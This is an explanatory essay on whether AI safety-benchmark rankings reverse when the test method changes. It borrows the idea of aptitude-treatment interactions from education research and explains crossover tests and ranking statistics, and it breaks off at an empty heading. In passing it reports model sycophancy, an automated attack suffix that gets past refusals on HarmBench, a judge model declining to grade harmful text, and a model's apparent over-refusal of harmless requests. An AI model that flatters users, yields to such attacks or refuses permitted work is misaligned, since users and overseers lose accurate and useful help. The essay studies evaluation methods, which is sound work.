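# Whether AI safety rankings reverse when the evaluation method changes

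## Safety rankings, test methods and the idea borrowed from education research

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when a question or task gives it a chance to do harm, such as by helping with a crime, repeating a prejudice or agreeing with a user who is wrong. Companies, universities and public institutes run these tests on many models and rank the models by score. The rankings do not always agree. One possible reason is that a testing method suits some kinds of model better than others, so the order depends partly on the method.

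*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for sycophancy, the habit of siding with whatever opinion the user has voiced. In one run, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion in 57.1% of its answers and Opus in 42.1%. In another, Opus did so in 75.0% and GPT-5.2 in 60.0%. Both runs used the same 70 questions, but in one the models picked from printed options and in the other they answered in their own words. A buyer who wanted the less sycophantic model could therefore choose either one, depending on which result they saw. Both companies have since released newer models, but a buyer comparing those would face the same difficulty.

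Such rankings guide purchases. Microsoft sells access to many companies' models through a catalogue called Foundry, and in June 2025 it added a safety leaderboard. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) presented the leaderboard as a way to weigh safety alongside quality, cost and speed, and recommended it especially for fields such as healthcare, education and finance. The ranking is based on a single set of harmful requests, presented in a single way. According to Microsoft, the testers send the requests directly, without the tricks attackers use to get around a model's refusals, and turn off the platform's content filters.

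Regulation also relies on comparisons between models. The European Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with a chapter on safety and security for the few providers of the most advanced models. A provider that follows the code may skip outside testing of a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. The provider makes this case partly by showing that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. These benchmarks measure capability rather than safety, but the reasoning has the same weakness, because it assumes that the two models would rank in the same order under a different method.

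### What a safety evaluation consists of

An evaluation has five parts: items, an elicitation method, responses, a scoring rule and an aggregate rate. One example is *HELM Safety*, a Stanford University suite in which Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues combined five benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. The smallest, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 plainly harmful requests. The largest, BBQ, has 58,492 questions about social prejudice.

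The elicitation method is how a test draws behaviour out of the model. In BBQ, the model reads a short scene about two people and must choose one of them or answer that it does not know. In HarmBench, the benchmark behind Microsoft's leaderboard, it receives a harmful request and writes a free-form reply. The elicitation method also includes the number of turns in the conversation, the realism of the scenario and the scaffold, which is the program around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or has answers reviewed. One scaffold in Gringras's experiment broke each question into sub-questions and sent them to separate calls of the same model. Those calls seldom received the multiple-choice options, so the scaffold also changed the question the model was answering.

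The response is what the model writes or does, and a scoring rule turns it into a number. For BBQ, Kaiyom and colleagues compared the chosen option with an answer key. For the other four benchmarks, they averaged the verdicts of two judges, which are language models that score another model's responses. When the team tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on the HarmBench responses of a model called DBRX, it gave a usable verdict on only 73% of them, while GPT-4o graded them all. Claude often declined to grade harmful text, mostly where the tested model was weak and its responses were bad. Dropping the ungraded responses would therefore make the worst models look safer than they are.

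The last step is to calculate the aggregate rate, usually the share of responses that count as safe, averaged over benchmarks. The choice of which results to include can move a model several places. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, lists HELM Safety results for eight models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of 0.00 on BBQ and an average of 0.87, but that average leaves out the zero. Including it would lower the average to 0.70 and move Gemini from joint fourth to seventh. Prejudice is unlikely to explain an exact zero on questions with three options, because blind guessing would get about a third of them right. A failure to read the model's answers is more likely, in which case leaving out the zero was sensible, but the model's rank still depends on that decision by the testers.

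This chain ends with the model's measured safety, which is the share of responses that a given test scores as safe. The buyer, however, wants to know the model's disposition, which the test is meant to reveal. Only one of the chain's five parts, the response, comes from the model.

### The aptitude-treatment interaction

Education researchers met a similar problem long before language models existed. A teaching method that works for one pupil may fail another, and a class average hides this. They call this pattern an aptitude-treatment interaction (ATI). *Aptitude-by-Treatment Interactions in Research on Educational Interventions* (Preacher and Sterba, 2019) follows the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow in defining an aptitude as any characteristic of a person that predicts their chance of success under a given treatment. The classic example is a 1941 study of arithmetic lessons.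 Drill appeared to work best for pupils of high aptitude, and lessons that stressed meaning appeared to work best for pupils of low aptitude, though a later reanalysis suggested that the finding was illusory.

Showing an interaction requires at least four numbers. Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, explain why with an example from psychotherapy. If one therapy works better than another for depressed patients, that alone does not show an interaction. Researchers must also find a second group, such as anxious patients, for whom the difference between the therapies is larger or smaller. In AI testing, models correspond to people, the elicitation method to the treatment, measured safety to the outcome, and the type of model to aptitude. The type that matters most here is the model family, meaning models from one developer that share a lineage of training,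 such as Claude, GPT or Llama. The sycophancy figures supply the four numbers because they cover two models, each tested by two methods. If the gap between the models changes with the method, there is an interaction. If the gap changes sign, so that the order of the models reverses, it is a crossover interaction.

### Where the comparison is imperfect

Teachers choose a method to change the pupil, whereas a test method changes the measurement and may leave the model's disposition as it was. Psychologists call this method variance, an idea that goes back to a 1959 article by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. They argued that differences between people's scores reflect the form of the test as well as the trait under study, and proposed measuring several traits by several methods each to tell the two apart. A method that added ten points to every model's score would not change a ranking, but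 one that raised some models' scores more than others could.

Smith and Sechrest, working in the ATI tradition, raise the related worry that an interaction may hold for only one outcome measure. For example, a therapy might raise self-esteem more in women than in men but show no such difference on any other measure. They therefore advise researchers to use several outcome measures. In AI testing, the method is part of the outcome measure, so the warning applies to every result.

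Scaffolds, the programs that models run inside, make it hard to separate treatment from measurement. Suppose a company uses a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises each draft. Users receive the revised answer, so the scaffold changes the product as well as the score. Buyers who will use the same scaffold should count its effect as part of what they are buying, but for everyone else it distorts the score.

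Education researchers would also compare the four numbers differently. They ask whether the order of the treatments reverses between persons, while the question here is whether the order of the models reverses between methods. When the test moved from printed options to free text, Opus gained 32.9 percentage points and GPT-5.2 gained 2.9. Free text gave both models a higher score, so an education researcher would see no reversal. A buyer would see one, because Opus started 15 points behind GPT-5.2 and gained 30 points more. The order of the models can therefore flip even when a method raises both scores, provided it raises one much more than the other. So even if the reversals that education researchers looked for turn out to be rare, reversals between models could be more common.

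The number of subjects is also a problem. Cronbach and Snow suggested about 100 people per treatment, and Smith and Sechrest, who repeat the figure, note that hardly any psychotherapy study reaches it. Gringras's comparison of answer formats covered five models, each from a different developer, so it cannot show whether a result for Opus 4.6 holds for the Claude family or only for that model. AI testers have one large advantage over education researchers, which is that they can give a model the same item afresh under every method. A pupil who has learned fractions by drill cannot unlearn them and start again with another teacher.

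### Noise, different properties and true interactions

Safety rankings can disagree because the scores differ by chance or because the tests measure different properties. They can also disagree because the method favours one model over another on the same property, and only this case is an interaction between model and method.

Noise is the first explanation to rule out. In the sycophancy comparison, each model answered 70 questions twice per format, once directly and once through a program that pooled several answers. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the gap between two models (the typical size of a chance difference) is about 6 percentage points if all 140 answers count as independent and about 8 if only the 70 questions do. Leads of 15 points are roughly two to two and a half times that size. Each lead on its own is suggestive, but too weak for a buyer to rely on heavily,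 especially because this pair was picked from ten possible pairs for being striking.

Tests of different properties can disagree without any error on either side. The Future of Life Institute reports four collections of safety tests for the models that were current in the spring of 2026, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai:

| Collection | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | GLM 5.1 |
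|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| CAIS AI Dashboard (lower is better) | 42.3 | 34.8 | 54.5 |

GPT-5.5 is ahead of Opus in the first two rows and behind in the last two. These results are compatible because the benchmarks measure different things. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. TrustLLM combines safety with truthfulness, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. The dashboard, from the Center for AI Safety, averages six dissimilar measures, including lying under pressure and overconfidence in exam answers. Each model leads on three of them, but nearly all of Opus's overall advantage comes from one, refusing hazardous questions about virology. Without that measure, the averages would be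 33.3 for Opus and 33.9 for GPT-5.5.

GLM 5.1 is harder to explain. It ranks first of the eight models on AIR-Bench but sixth on HELM Safety. Its lowest HELM Safety result is 0.46 on XSTest, which penalizes models for refusing harmless requests as well as for helping with harmful ones. Over-caution would produce this pattern, but it cannot be the full explanation, because GLM also had the lowest score of the eight (0.81) on SimpleSafetyTests, and an over-cautious model should do well on that benchmark's 100 plainly harmful requests. The published scores are not enough to determine what else is involved.

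In a true interaction, the property and the items stay the same while the method changes, and the gap changes by more than chance would produce. Gringras's sycophancy result comes close. Its main weakness is that the scoring changed along with the answer format. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the free text. Gringras therefore attributes the differences to the whole procedure, not to the answer format alone. Some of Opus's gain could in principle come from the judge giving higher scores to Opus's writing style.

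It is sometimes debatable whether a change of method also changes the property being measured. Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench twice, first with plain requests and then with an attack suffix added, a string of gibberish generated by an automated search to overcome refusals. On the plain requests, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 and GPT-4o mini 0.849. With the suffix, Haiku fell to 0.625 and GPT-4o mini only to 0.765. This is a crossover if the suffix is just another way of asking, but if resistance to attack is a separate property, the two runs measured different things. More data would not settle the question, because the answer depends on what the test is for, which the testers have to decide before they look at the scores. The choice of method matters to Microsoft's customers either way, because a leaderboard based only on plain requests would rank Haiku above GPT-4o mini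 even for a buyer whose users will try to break the model.

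## When an interaction reverses a ranking

Suppose testers put the same questions to two models, A and B, once with printed options and once with room for a free-text answer, and record the percentage of safe responses. In this fictional example, the method makes no difference to the comparison:

| | Multiple choice | Free text | Gain from free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| Model B | 70 | 74 | +4 |
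| Gap (A minus B) | +10 | +10 | 0 |

The gap is model A's rate minus model B's rate. The interaction is the free-text gap minus the multiple-choice gap. Here the interaction is zero because free text adds 4 points to both models' rates, so a reader could predict model B's 74 from the other three rates. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) defines an interaction as a failure of this kind of addition.

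Now suppose that free text suits model B better and adds 11 points to its score:

| | Multiple choice | Free text | Gain from free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| Model B | 70 | 81 | +11 |
| Gap (A minus B) | +10 | +3 | −7 |

The interaction is −7 points. Model A still leads under both methods, so the interaction is ordinal. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) uses the term "attenuated" for interactions that shrink or remove a difference without reversing it. Attenuation can still matter to a buyer, who might pay extra for a model that is 10 points safer but not for one that is 3 points safer.

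If free text adds 22 points to model B's score, the order changes:

| | Multiple choice | Free text | Gain from free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| Model B | 70 | 92 | +22 |
| Gap (A minus B) | +10 | −8 | −18 |

An interaction that reverses a ranking is called a crossover interaction. The free-text gap equals the multiple-choice gap plus the interaction, so the order reverses only if the interaction has the opposite sign to the multiple-choice gap and is larger in size. Model B is 10 points behind on multiple choice, so to overtake model A on free text it has to gain over 10 points more than model A does. An interaction of −7 points would leave these two models in the same order, but it would reverse a pair that started 5 points apart. Closely matched models can therefore change places even when the method has only a modest effect on the gap between them.

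Berrington de González and Cox list "quantitative" and "removable" as other names for ordinal interactions, and "qualitative" and "disordinal" as other names for crossover interactions. The term "removable" is used because stretching or squeezing the measurement scale can make some interactions disappear. A crossover survives any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order, as Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) explain.

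### Crossovers that run one way only

In both the crossover table and the sycophancy comparison, the models swap ranks when the method changes, but the methods keep the same order for each model. The interaction in the crossover table is −18 points whether one subtracts the gaps between models or the gains between methods, but only the gaps change sign.

Suppose model A had scored 76 with free text and model B 84. The gaps between the models would still be +10 and −8, and the interaction would still be −18. Switching to free text would still reverse the ranking, but it would now lower model A's score and raise model B's.

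The ranking of the methods can also reverse while the ranking of the models stays the same. Suppose that switching to free text lowers model A's score from 90 to 85 and raises model B's from 60 to 70. Model A leads under both methods, but it scores higher without free text, while model B scores higher with it. An education researcher would call this a crossover, but for a buyer choosing between the models it is an ordinal interaction.

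A graph can hide a reversal, depending on which variable is on the horizontal axis. If the methods are on the axis and each model has its own line, the lines cross when the models change rank. The same scores may produce lines that never meet when the models are on the axis and each method has a line.

### A significant interaction may not be a reversal

The usual test for an interaction checks whether the difference between the gaps is larger than chance would produce. An ordinal interaction can pass this test just as a crossover can. Smith and Sechrest point out that researchers often treat a crossover as firmer evidence of an interaction, although a significant ordinal interaction is just as dependable. That holds for detecting an interaction, but to show that a ranking reverses, testers must also show that the two gaps have opposite signs and that each is distinguishable from zero.

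A medical trial of 1,001 patients found a significant interaction but no significant reversal. Surgeons operated on burst aneurysms in the brain, cooling half the patients during the operation. Among men, 69% of the cooled patients recovered well, against 57% of the others. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2010), in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, report that the interaction between sex and treatment was significant, with a p-value of 0.03. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) The evidence that cooling harms women is weak, because the deficit among them, 1.4 points before rounding, has a standard error of nearly 4 points, calculated from the patient counts, and a test designed to detect reversals gave a p-value above 0.2.

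Bayman and colleagues also estimated the probability of a reversal directly, using a model that assumed beforehand that the groups were probably similar. The data raised that probability from 0.16 to 0.64, which makes a reversal more likely than not but far from established. The probability of a reversal large enough to matter to doctors, which they set at roughly 10 points in each direction, was effectively zero.

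Berrington de González and Cox give an example of a reversal with good evidence for both directions. In a study of British women, those of normal weight who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of those who had never used it (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.99). Among obese women, users had 0.67 times the risk (0.49 to 0.91). A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and the first interval is entirely above 1 while the second is entirely below it.

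### The Gail-Simon test

The statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a formal test for reversals in 1985. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) describes it as the most widely used. With two conditions, the analyst divides the gap in each by its standard error. If the two ratios have the same sign, there is no evidence of a reversal. If the signs differ, the p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the absolute value of the ratio closer to zero. A reversal is therefore significant at the 5% level only if the gaps have opposite signs and each is more than about 1.645 standard errors from zero.

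A threshold of 1.645 standard errors is enough here. The more familiar 1.96 allows for errors in both directions, but a false alarm requires an error in one particular direction. False alarms are most likely when the first gap is truly large and the second is truly zero. The first gap then almost always passes the threshold, so a false alarm depends on whether the second gap is measured at more than 1.645 standard errors on the opposite side of zero from the first. This happens by chance 5% of the time.

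Some economists had used the stricter threshold to correct for testing two gaps at once. *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (Miller, Molinari and Stoye, 2024) shows that this correction is unnecessary when the two estimates are independent or positively correlated, and that p-values computed with it can be halved. Even without the correction, the test is very cautious when both gaps are close to zero. It raises a false alarm only 0.5% of the time when both are exactly zero, but it also misses many small real reversals.

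Suppose each of the four rates in the crossover table comes from 200 independent responses. The standard error of a gap is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/200 over the two models, where p is a model's safety rate as a fraction. This gives 4.3 percentage points for multiple choice and 3.2 for free text. The +10 gap is 2.3 standard errors from zero, and the −8 gap is 2.5. Both pass the threshold, and the p-value is about 0.01.

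If model A scores 90 instead of 84 with free text, the free-text gap shrinks to −2. The interaction is now −12 points with a standard error of 5.2, which is significant (p ≈ 0.02). But the gap of −2 is 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the Gail-Simon p-value is 0.24. The models change places in the table and the interaction is significant, but the data do not show that model B is really ahead with free text.

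AI testers often use the same questions under both methods, so their two gaps are not independent. They are probably positively correlated, because a question on which model A beats model B in one format will often favour A in the other. Miller and colleagues find that the threshold of 1.645 also holds for negative correlations down to about −0.75. Based on rough standard errors, the two 15-point leads in the sycophancy comparison between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 would pass if someone had chosen that pair before seeing the scores.

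With more than two conditions, the test squares the ratio of each gap to its standard error, sums the squares separately for positive and negative gaps, and compares the smaller sum with a threshold. *The FREQ Procedure*, a SAS manual page, gives the formulas. The threshold is 2.71 for two conditions, which is 1.645 squared. It rises to about 5.43 for four, because with more gaps, some are more likely to fall on the wrong side by chance.

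Gail and Simon's example compared two treatments for breast cancer, one with the drug tamoxifen and one without, in four groups of patients. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, list the gaps in the share of patients free of disease after three years. Among younger patients with low levels of a hormone receptor, the treatment without tamoxifen was ahead by 16.3 points, with a standard error of 7.9. In the other three groups it was behind by 11.4, 4.7 and 15.1 points. Dividing each gap by its standard error and squaring the result gives 4.3 for the positive gap and a total of 10.9 for the three negative ones. The smaller figure, 4.3, would be large enough to establish a reversal with two groups but not with four, and *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) gives the p-value as 0.0877. The result depended on the outcome measure, since the same test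 did find a reversal when analysts compared relapse rates over time instead.

The same procedure works for two AI models under four test methods. If the test finds no reversal, that would not prove that their order is stable, because the test often lacks the power to detect real reversals.

### Methods that differ by degree

Some features of a test vary by degree, such as the number of turns in a conversation. Preacher and Sterba give the standard equation for an interaction with a continuous variable. Adapted to two models, it reads:

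safety = b0 + b1·x + b2·z + b3·x·z

Here x is the number of turns, and z is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. Model B's line differs from model A's by b2 + b3·x. The lines cross where this difference is zero, at x = −b2/b3. The interaction is b3, the difference between the slopes.

Suppose model A's safety rate after x turns is 92 − 2x and model B's is 82 − x, so model A loses 2 points with each turn and model B loses 1. Then b2 is −10, b3 is +1, and the lines cross at 10 turns, where both models score 72. If testers ran conversations of up to 20 turns, they would see model B ahead after turn 10. If they stopped at 5 turns, they would see model A ahead throughout, by 82 to 77 at turn 5. The equation would still give a crossing at 10 turns, but only by assuming that both lines stay straight beyond the observed range. Any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, so a crossing is evidence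 of a reversal only if it lies within that range.

Smith and Sechrest illustrate the danger of extrapolation with an imaginary study of two psychotherapies. The therapies work equally well when therapists have two years' experience, and one works better when they have four. Extending the lines back to zero years suggests that beginners should use the other therapy, although the study included no beginners. Curves of almost any shape can pass through two points, so Smith and Sechrest recommend at least three for modelling change.

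The crossing point is an estimate and needs a margin of error. *The Interaction Between POMC rs2071345 Polymorphism and Alcohol Dependence in Anxiety Symptoms*, which compares two genetic groups of male problem drinkers, puts the crossing at −0.17 on its scale of alcohol dependence, with a 95% interval from −1.09 to 0.75. The whole interval lies within the range of the drinkers' scores. If it extended beyond that range, the lines might not have crossed among the people in the study.

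Even a crossing inside the range does not show that either model is reliably ahead on its own side. To check this, researchers use a technique that Palmer Johnson and Jerzy Neyman published in 1936. It finds the values of x at which the confidence interval for the gap excludes zero, which Preacher and Sterba call the region of significance. In the conversation example, the interval might exclude zero below 6 turns and above 14. Model A would then be reliably safer in short conversations and model B in long ones, but the data would not show which was safer in between. If the interval excluded zero only below 6 turns, the data would not reliably show that the ranking reverses.

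Education researchers usually draw the graph differently, with the pupil's aptitude on the horizontal axis and one line for each teaching method. For AI models, the axis might show size, with one line for each test method. The lines cross at the size where both methods give the same score, but the order of the models depends on the slopes of the lines, not on where they cross. If safety scores rise with size under one method and fall under the other, larger models rank first in one test and last in the other, even if the lines never cross.

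### Rankings of many models

A leaderboard may contain dozens of models, so testers often summarize the agreement between two rankings in a single number. To calculate one such number, Kendall's tau, they count the pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the number of pairs put in opposite orders, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

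Suppose one method ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, D, E. Nine of the ten pairs agree and one disagrees, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. With ten models and the same swap at the top, 44 of 45 pairs agree and tau is 0.96. Tau would be the same if the bottom two models had changed places, which few buyers would care about. Larger changes can also leave tau fairly high. If the best of ten models falls to last place and the other nine keep their order, tau is 0.6.

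Kendall's W extends the idea to three or more rankings. The tester adds up each model's ranks over all the methods and measures how widely the totals spread. If every method gives the same order, the totals are as far apart as they can be and W is 1. If the methods cancel each other out, all the totals are equal and W is 0. With m methods and n models, the formula is:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their average. Suppose two methods rank five models in the order A, B, C, D, E and a third ranks them B, A, C, D, E. The totals are 4, 5, 9, 12 and 15, with an average of 9, so S is 86. W is therefore 0.96, even though the third method disagrees with the other two about which model is safest.

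Both measures also ignore the size of the gaps. Tau falls by the same amount whether two models that swap places are 0.2 points apart or 20. A low tau may therefore be mostly noise when the models' scores are close together, and tau can be high even when there is a large, well-established reversal at the top. A buyer choosing between the two leading models needs the gap between them under each method, with its standard error.

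## What the search for aptitude-treatment interactions found

The search for aptitude-treatment interactions began with Lee Cronbach's presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1957), which described a profession split into two camps. Experimenters compared treatments, such as two ways of teaching, to find the one with the best average result, and counted differences between people as error. Correlational psychologists measured those differences and used them to predict who would succeed at college or in a job, but took the college or job as given. Neither camp could tell which treatment suited which person, so Cronbach proposed studying people and treatments together.

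The argument used graphs of outcome against aptitude, with one line for each treatment. If one line is higher throughout, everyone should receive that treatment, and an aptitude test does not help choose between treatments, even if it predicts very well who will succeed. If the lines cross, people on either side of the crossing should receive different treatments.

The treatment with the best average can be the wrong choice. Suppose half of a school's pupils are strong and half are weak. With lesson A, the strong pupils score 80 and the weak pupils score 50. With lesson B, the strong pupils score 55 and the weak pupils score 78. With lesson C, everyone scores 70. Lesson C has the best average, but the school would average 79 if it gave lesson A to the strong pupils and lesson B to the weak ones.

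Cronbach's one detailed example came from Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna. Some children watched a film, while others read the text of its soundtrack. The two groups understood the story about equally well on average. But scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with understanding of the film and only 0.30 with understanding of the text. If comprehension scores were equally spread out in both groups, children one standard deviation above average on the mental test would do 0.47 standard deviations better, on average, with the film than with the text. Children equally far below average would do better with the text by the same margin.

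For a teacher choosing between the two versions, this is a crossover. But a ranking of the children would mostly stay the same, because children with higher test scores tended to do better with both versions, with a larger lead when they watched the film.

Cronbach could not explain the result, but he thought that findings like it, once replicated and explained, would lead to teaching methods designed for different kinds of pupil. "My argument rests on the assumption that such aptitude-treatment interactions exist," he told the audience. He believed the literature already contained a good deal of evidence for them.

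### How researchers tested the idea

In the standard design, researchers measure an aptitude before the teaching starts, assign pupils to teaching methods at random and give everyone the same final test. For each method, they then fit a line that predicts the final score from the aptitude, and they compare the slopes. Random assignment is needed because pupils who choose a method may differ in other ways from those who avoid it.

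Edelsbrunner, Tetzlaff and colleagues, in *Beyond linear regression*, analyse a recent experiment of this kind with 593 pupils from 38 school classes. Half of each class had three lessons on how to run a fair experiment by changing only one thing at a time. The other half explored experiments on their own. The researchers had measured prior knowledge, reasoning ability and reading comprehension, and found a significant interaction with reasoning ability. The lessons helped strong reasoners more than weak ones.

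Early studies were usually smaller and less tidy. In 1968 George Domino compared college students' grades in courses that encouraged conformity, for example through memorization and compulsory attendance, with their grades in courses that encouraged independent work. Students whose personality tests showed a drive to achieve independently got better grades in the courses that encouraged independent work, while students who preferred to achieve by conforming got better grades in the courses that encouraged conformity. The students were not randomly assigned to courses, so the pattern could have other causes.

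Domino then ran an experiment, which Snow (1976) describes in *Research on Aptitudes*, a review of the field. One instructor taught four sections of an introductory psychology course, two in each style, and Domino randomly assigned students with extreme scores to one style or the other. Domino (1970) reports in *Interactive Effects of Achievement Orientation and Teaching Style on Academic Achievement* that students whose teaching matched their personality did better on multiple-choice questions, showed more factual knowledge in their essays, and rated the teacher as more effective.

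Another crossover seemed to replicate. In 1973 Dowaliby and Schumer found that anxious students learned more when the teacher did most of the talking, while calmer students learned more when they took part. Domino found the same result the next year in a college English course.

Researchers had difficulty finding out what these results had in common. A course can be structured without the teacher doing all the talking, so Penelope Peterson varied structure and participation separately. One teacher taught a two-week unit to four high-school classes with 94 pupils in total, and each class received a different combination. According to Snow, the results roughly agreed with Domino's experiment but complicated the explanation of Dowaliby and Schumer's findings. They also showed that the theory Cronbach and Snow had built on such studies was too simple. Peterson's study could not settle the matter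 either, because each combination had only one class of about 24 pupils, so the effect of the teaching would be hard to tell from the effect of an unusual class.

### The verdicts of the 1970s

In 1970 Glenn Bracht reviewed 90 studies comparing teaching methods for different kinds of pupil and found only five crossovers. Cronbach and Snow concluded in their 1977 handbook, as Snow summarizes it, that the existence of interactions was clearly established. They added that some findings were replicable, but few were well understood and none was ready for use in teaching.

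The two reviews differ partly because Bracht was looking for crossovers, while Cronbach and Snow also accepted ordinal interactions. Snow admits that early writers, himself included, had ignored ordinal interactions, and argues that the distinction is unimportant for research because both kinds have the same theoretical implications. That is reasonable for someone who wants to understand how people learn, but Bracht's discouraging count is more informative for anyone who has to choose one method or one AI model.

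Cronbach had become much more pessimistic by 1975, when he addressed the American Psychological Association again. Von Hippel and Schuetze (2025), in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, quote his complaint that "successive studies employing the same treatment variable find different interactions." Cronbach suspected that the interactions themselves depended on further variables. For example, anxiety might change the effect of a teaching method only among able pupils, or only in certain schools. He warned that researchers who followed this reasoning would enter a "hall of mirrors that extends to infinity".

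With ten pupil characteristics and one pair of teaching methods, researchers can test ten simple interactions. If pairs of characteristics can jointly change the effect of the method, there are 45 more to test, and groups of three add another 120. Cronbach doubted that social scientists could ever establish reliable generalizations about such interactions with the sample sizes they had.

AI testers could face the problem Cronbach described, where each interaction may depend on further conditions. For example, a finding that free text favours Claude models over GPT models might hold for sycophancy but not for dangerous requests, or with one judge but not another.

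Positive findings continued, and in some fields they became the norm. In *Aptitude-treatment interaction studies in second language acquisition*, Vatz, Tare and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed reported significant interactions between learners' cognitive abilities and the type of language teaching. But few used a rigorous design that gave some learners teaching matched to their abilities and others mismatched teaching. The high rate of significant results is therefore weak evidence that language teachers should sort students by ability.

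### Learning styles

The most popular version of Cronbach's idea is that people have learning styles, so that a "visual learner" would learn best from pictures and a verbal learner from words. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) cites an earlier review that described 71 schemes for classifying learners. One company charged about $5 per pupil for its test and $1,225 for a training course that certified teachers.

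Pashler and colleagues set out what evidence would justify this spending. Researchers must divide students by learning style, randomly assign the students in each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The best method for one group must then differ from the best method for another. Brown, in *The persistence of matching teaching and learning styles*, likewise calls such a crossover the only formal test of the idea.

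A significant interaction alone would not meet this standard, because one method may still be best for everyone. In 2018 Cuevas and Dawson found that college students who formed mental images of statements remembered more of them than students who thought about how the words sounded, whatever their supposed learning style.

Pashler and colleagues found plenty of evidence that people have preferences about how they learn, but virtually none of the required crossover. Very few studies had used a suitable design, and several of those contradicted the theory. For example, Laura Massa and Richard Mayer concluded that their results did not support teaching different types of learner differently (The Wilson Quarterly, 2010). Pashler and colleagues added that many versions of the theory remained untested.

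Later reviews mostly agree. Australian Catholic University's *Learning styles* describes Peterson and Meissel's 2015 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of studies) of 15 studies of one popular classification of learning styles. The average benefit of matching teaching to students' styles was close to zero. In 2025 Hattie and O'Leary reviewed 17 meta-analyses covering more than 100,000 students, and the University of Twente's *Why is it time to move beyond Learning Styles?* reports that their overall result was virtually zero.

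One recent meta-analysis of 21 studies with 1,712 learners found some support for matching teaching to the learner's style. Matched teaching raised scores by an average of 0.31 standard deviations compared with unmatched teaching, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.57. However, only five of the studies met the reviewers' quality standards, and only 26% of the outcome measures showed a benefit from matching for at least two styles, which a crossover requires.

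Matching teaching method to learning style can have an average benefit even without a crossover, when the same method is best for both groups. Suppose pictures raise visual learners' scores by 0.72 standard deviations compared with text, and verbal learners' scores by 0.10. Compared with mismatching, matching then raises visual learners' scores by 0.72 and lowers verbal learners' scores by 0.10, because they receive text. With equal numbers in each group, the average benefit is 0.31, but giving everyone pictures would produce the highest scores. The average benefit of matching is half the interaction between style and method, so it can be positive whether the interaction is ordinal or a crossover.

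Luck alone could also produce a figure close to 26%. If two teaching methods were equally good for everyone, matched pupils would come out ahead in each of two groups about half the time, and in both groups about a quarter of the time, provided that any lead counted, however small. The reviewers judged the benefits too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use.

### Project MATCH

Learning-styles research might have failed because most of the studies were poor, but that explanation does not easily fit Project MATCH, an eight-year, $27 million study of alcohol treatment. The US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism began sponsoring it in 1989. Many clinicians believed that problem drinkers would do better if each received the therapy that suited them, and the project tested this belief on 1,726 people.

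The researchers ran two parallel trials, one with 952 outpatients and the other with 774 people who had just finished treatment in a hospital or day clinic. In each trial, they randomly assigned people to one of three therapies over 12 weeks. Cognitive behavioural therapy taught skills for coping with situations that lead to drinking. Motivational enhancement therapy used a few sessions to strengthen the client's own reasons for stopping. Twelve-step facilitation prepared clients to take part in Alcoholics Anonymous.

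Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down which clients they expected to do best in which therapy. Their main predictions concerned ten characteristics, including the severity of the drinking, psychiatric problems, motivation, sex and how much friends and family supported drinking. Clients with little motivation to change, for example, were expected to benefit most from motivational therapy.

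Clients in all three therapies were drinking much less a year after treatment, but only one of the ten characteristics made the predicted difference, and only among outpatients. Outpatients with few psychiatric problems had more days without alcohol after twelve-step facilitation than after cognitive behavioural therapy. Among those with more severe problems, neither therapy was clearly better, so the result was not a crossover, in which each therapy would be better for one group. Later analyses found a few other matches, such as an advantage of motivational therapy for angry clients.

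Project MATCH had over 300 outpatients per therapy, about three times the number that Cronbach and Snow recommended, and its researchers did not search for patterns after the fact. The matching hypotheses concerned differences between therapies, so testing them did not require an untreated group. The lack of one does weaken any claim that the therapies worked, since, as some critics objected, patients might have improved anyway. A more relevant problem is that the therapists were better trained and more closely supervised than most addiction counsellors, and good therapists may get similar results from different methods. Matching could matter more in ordinary clinics, though the project gives no evidence that it does.

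### How often interactions replicate

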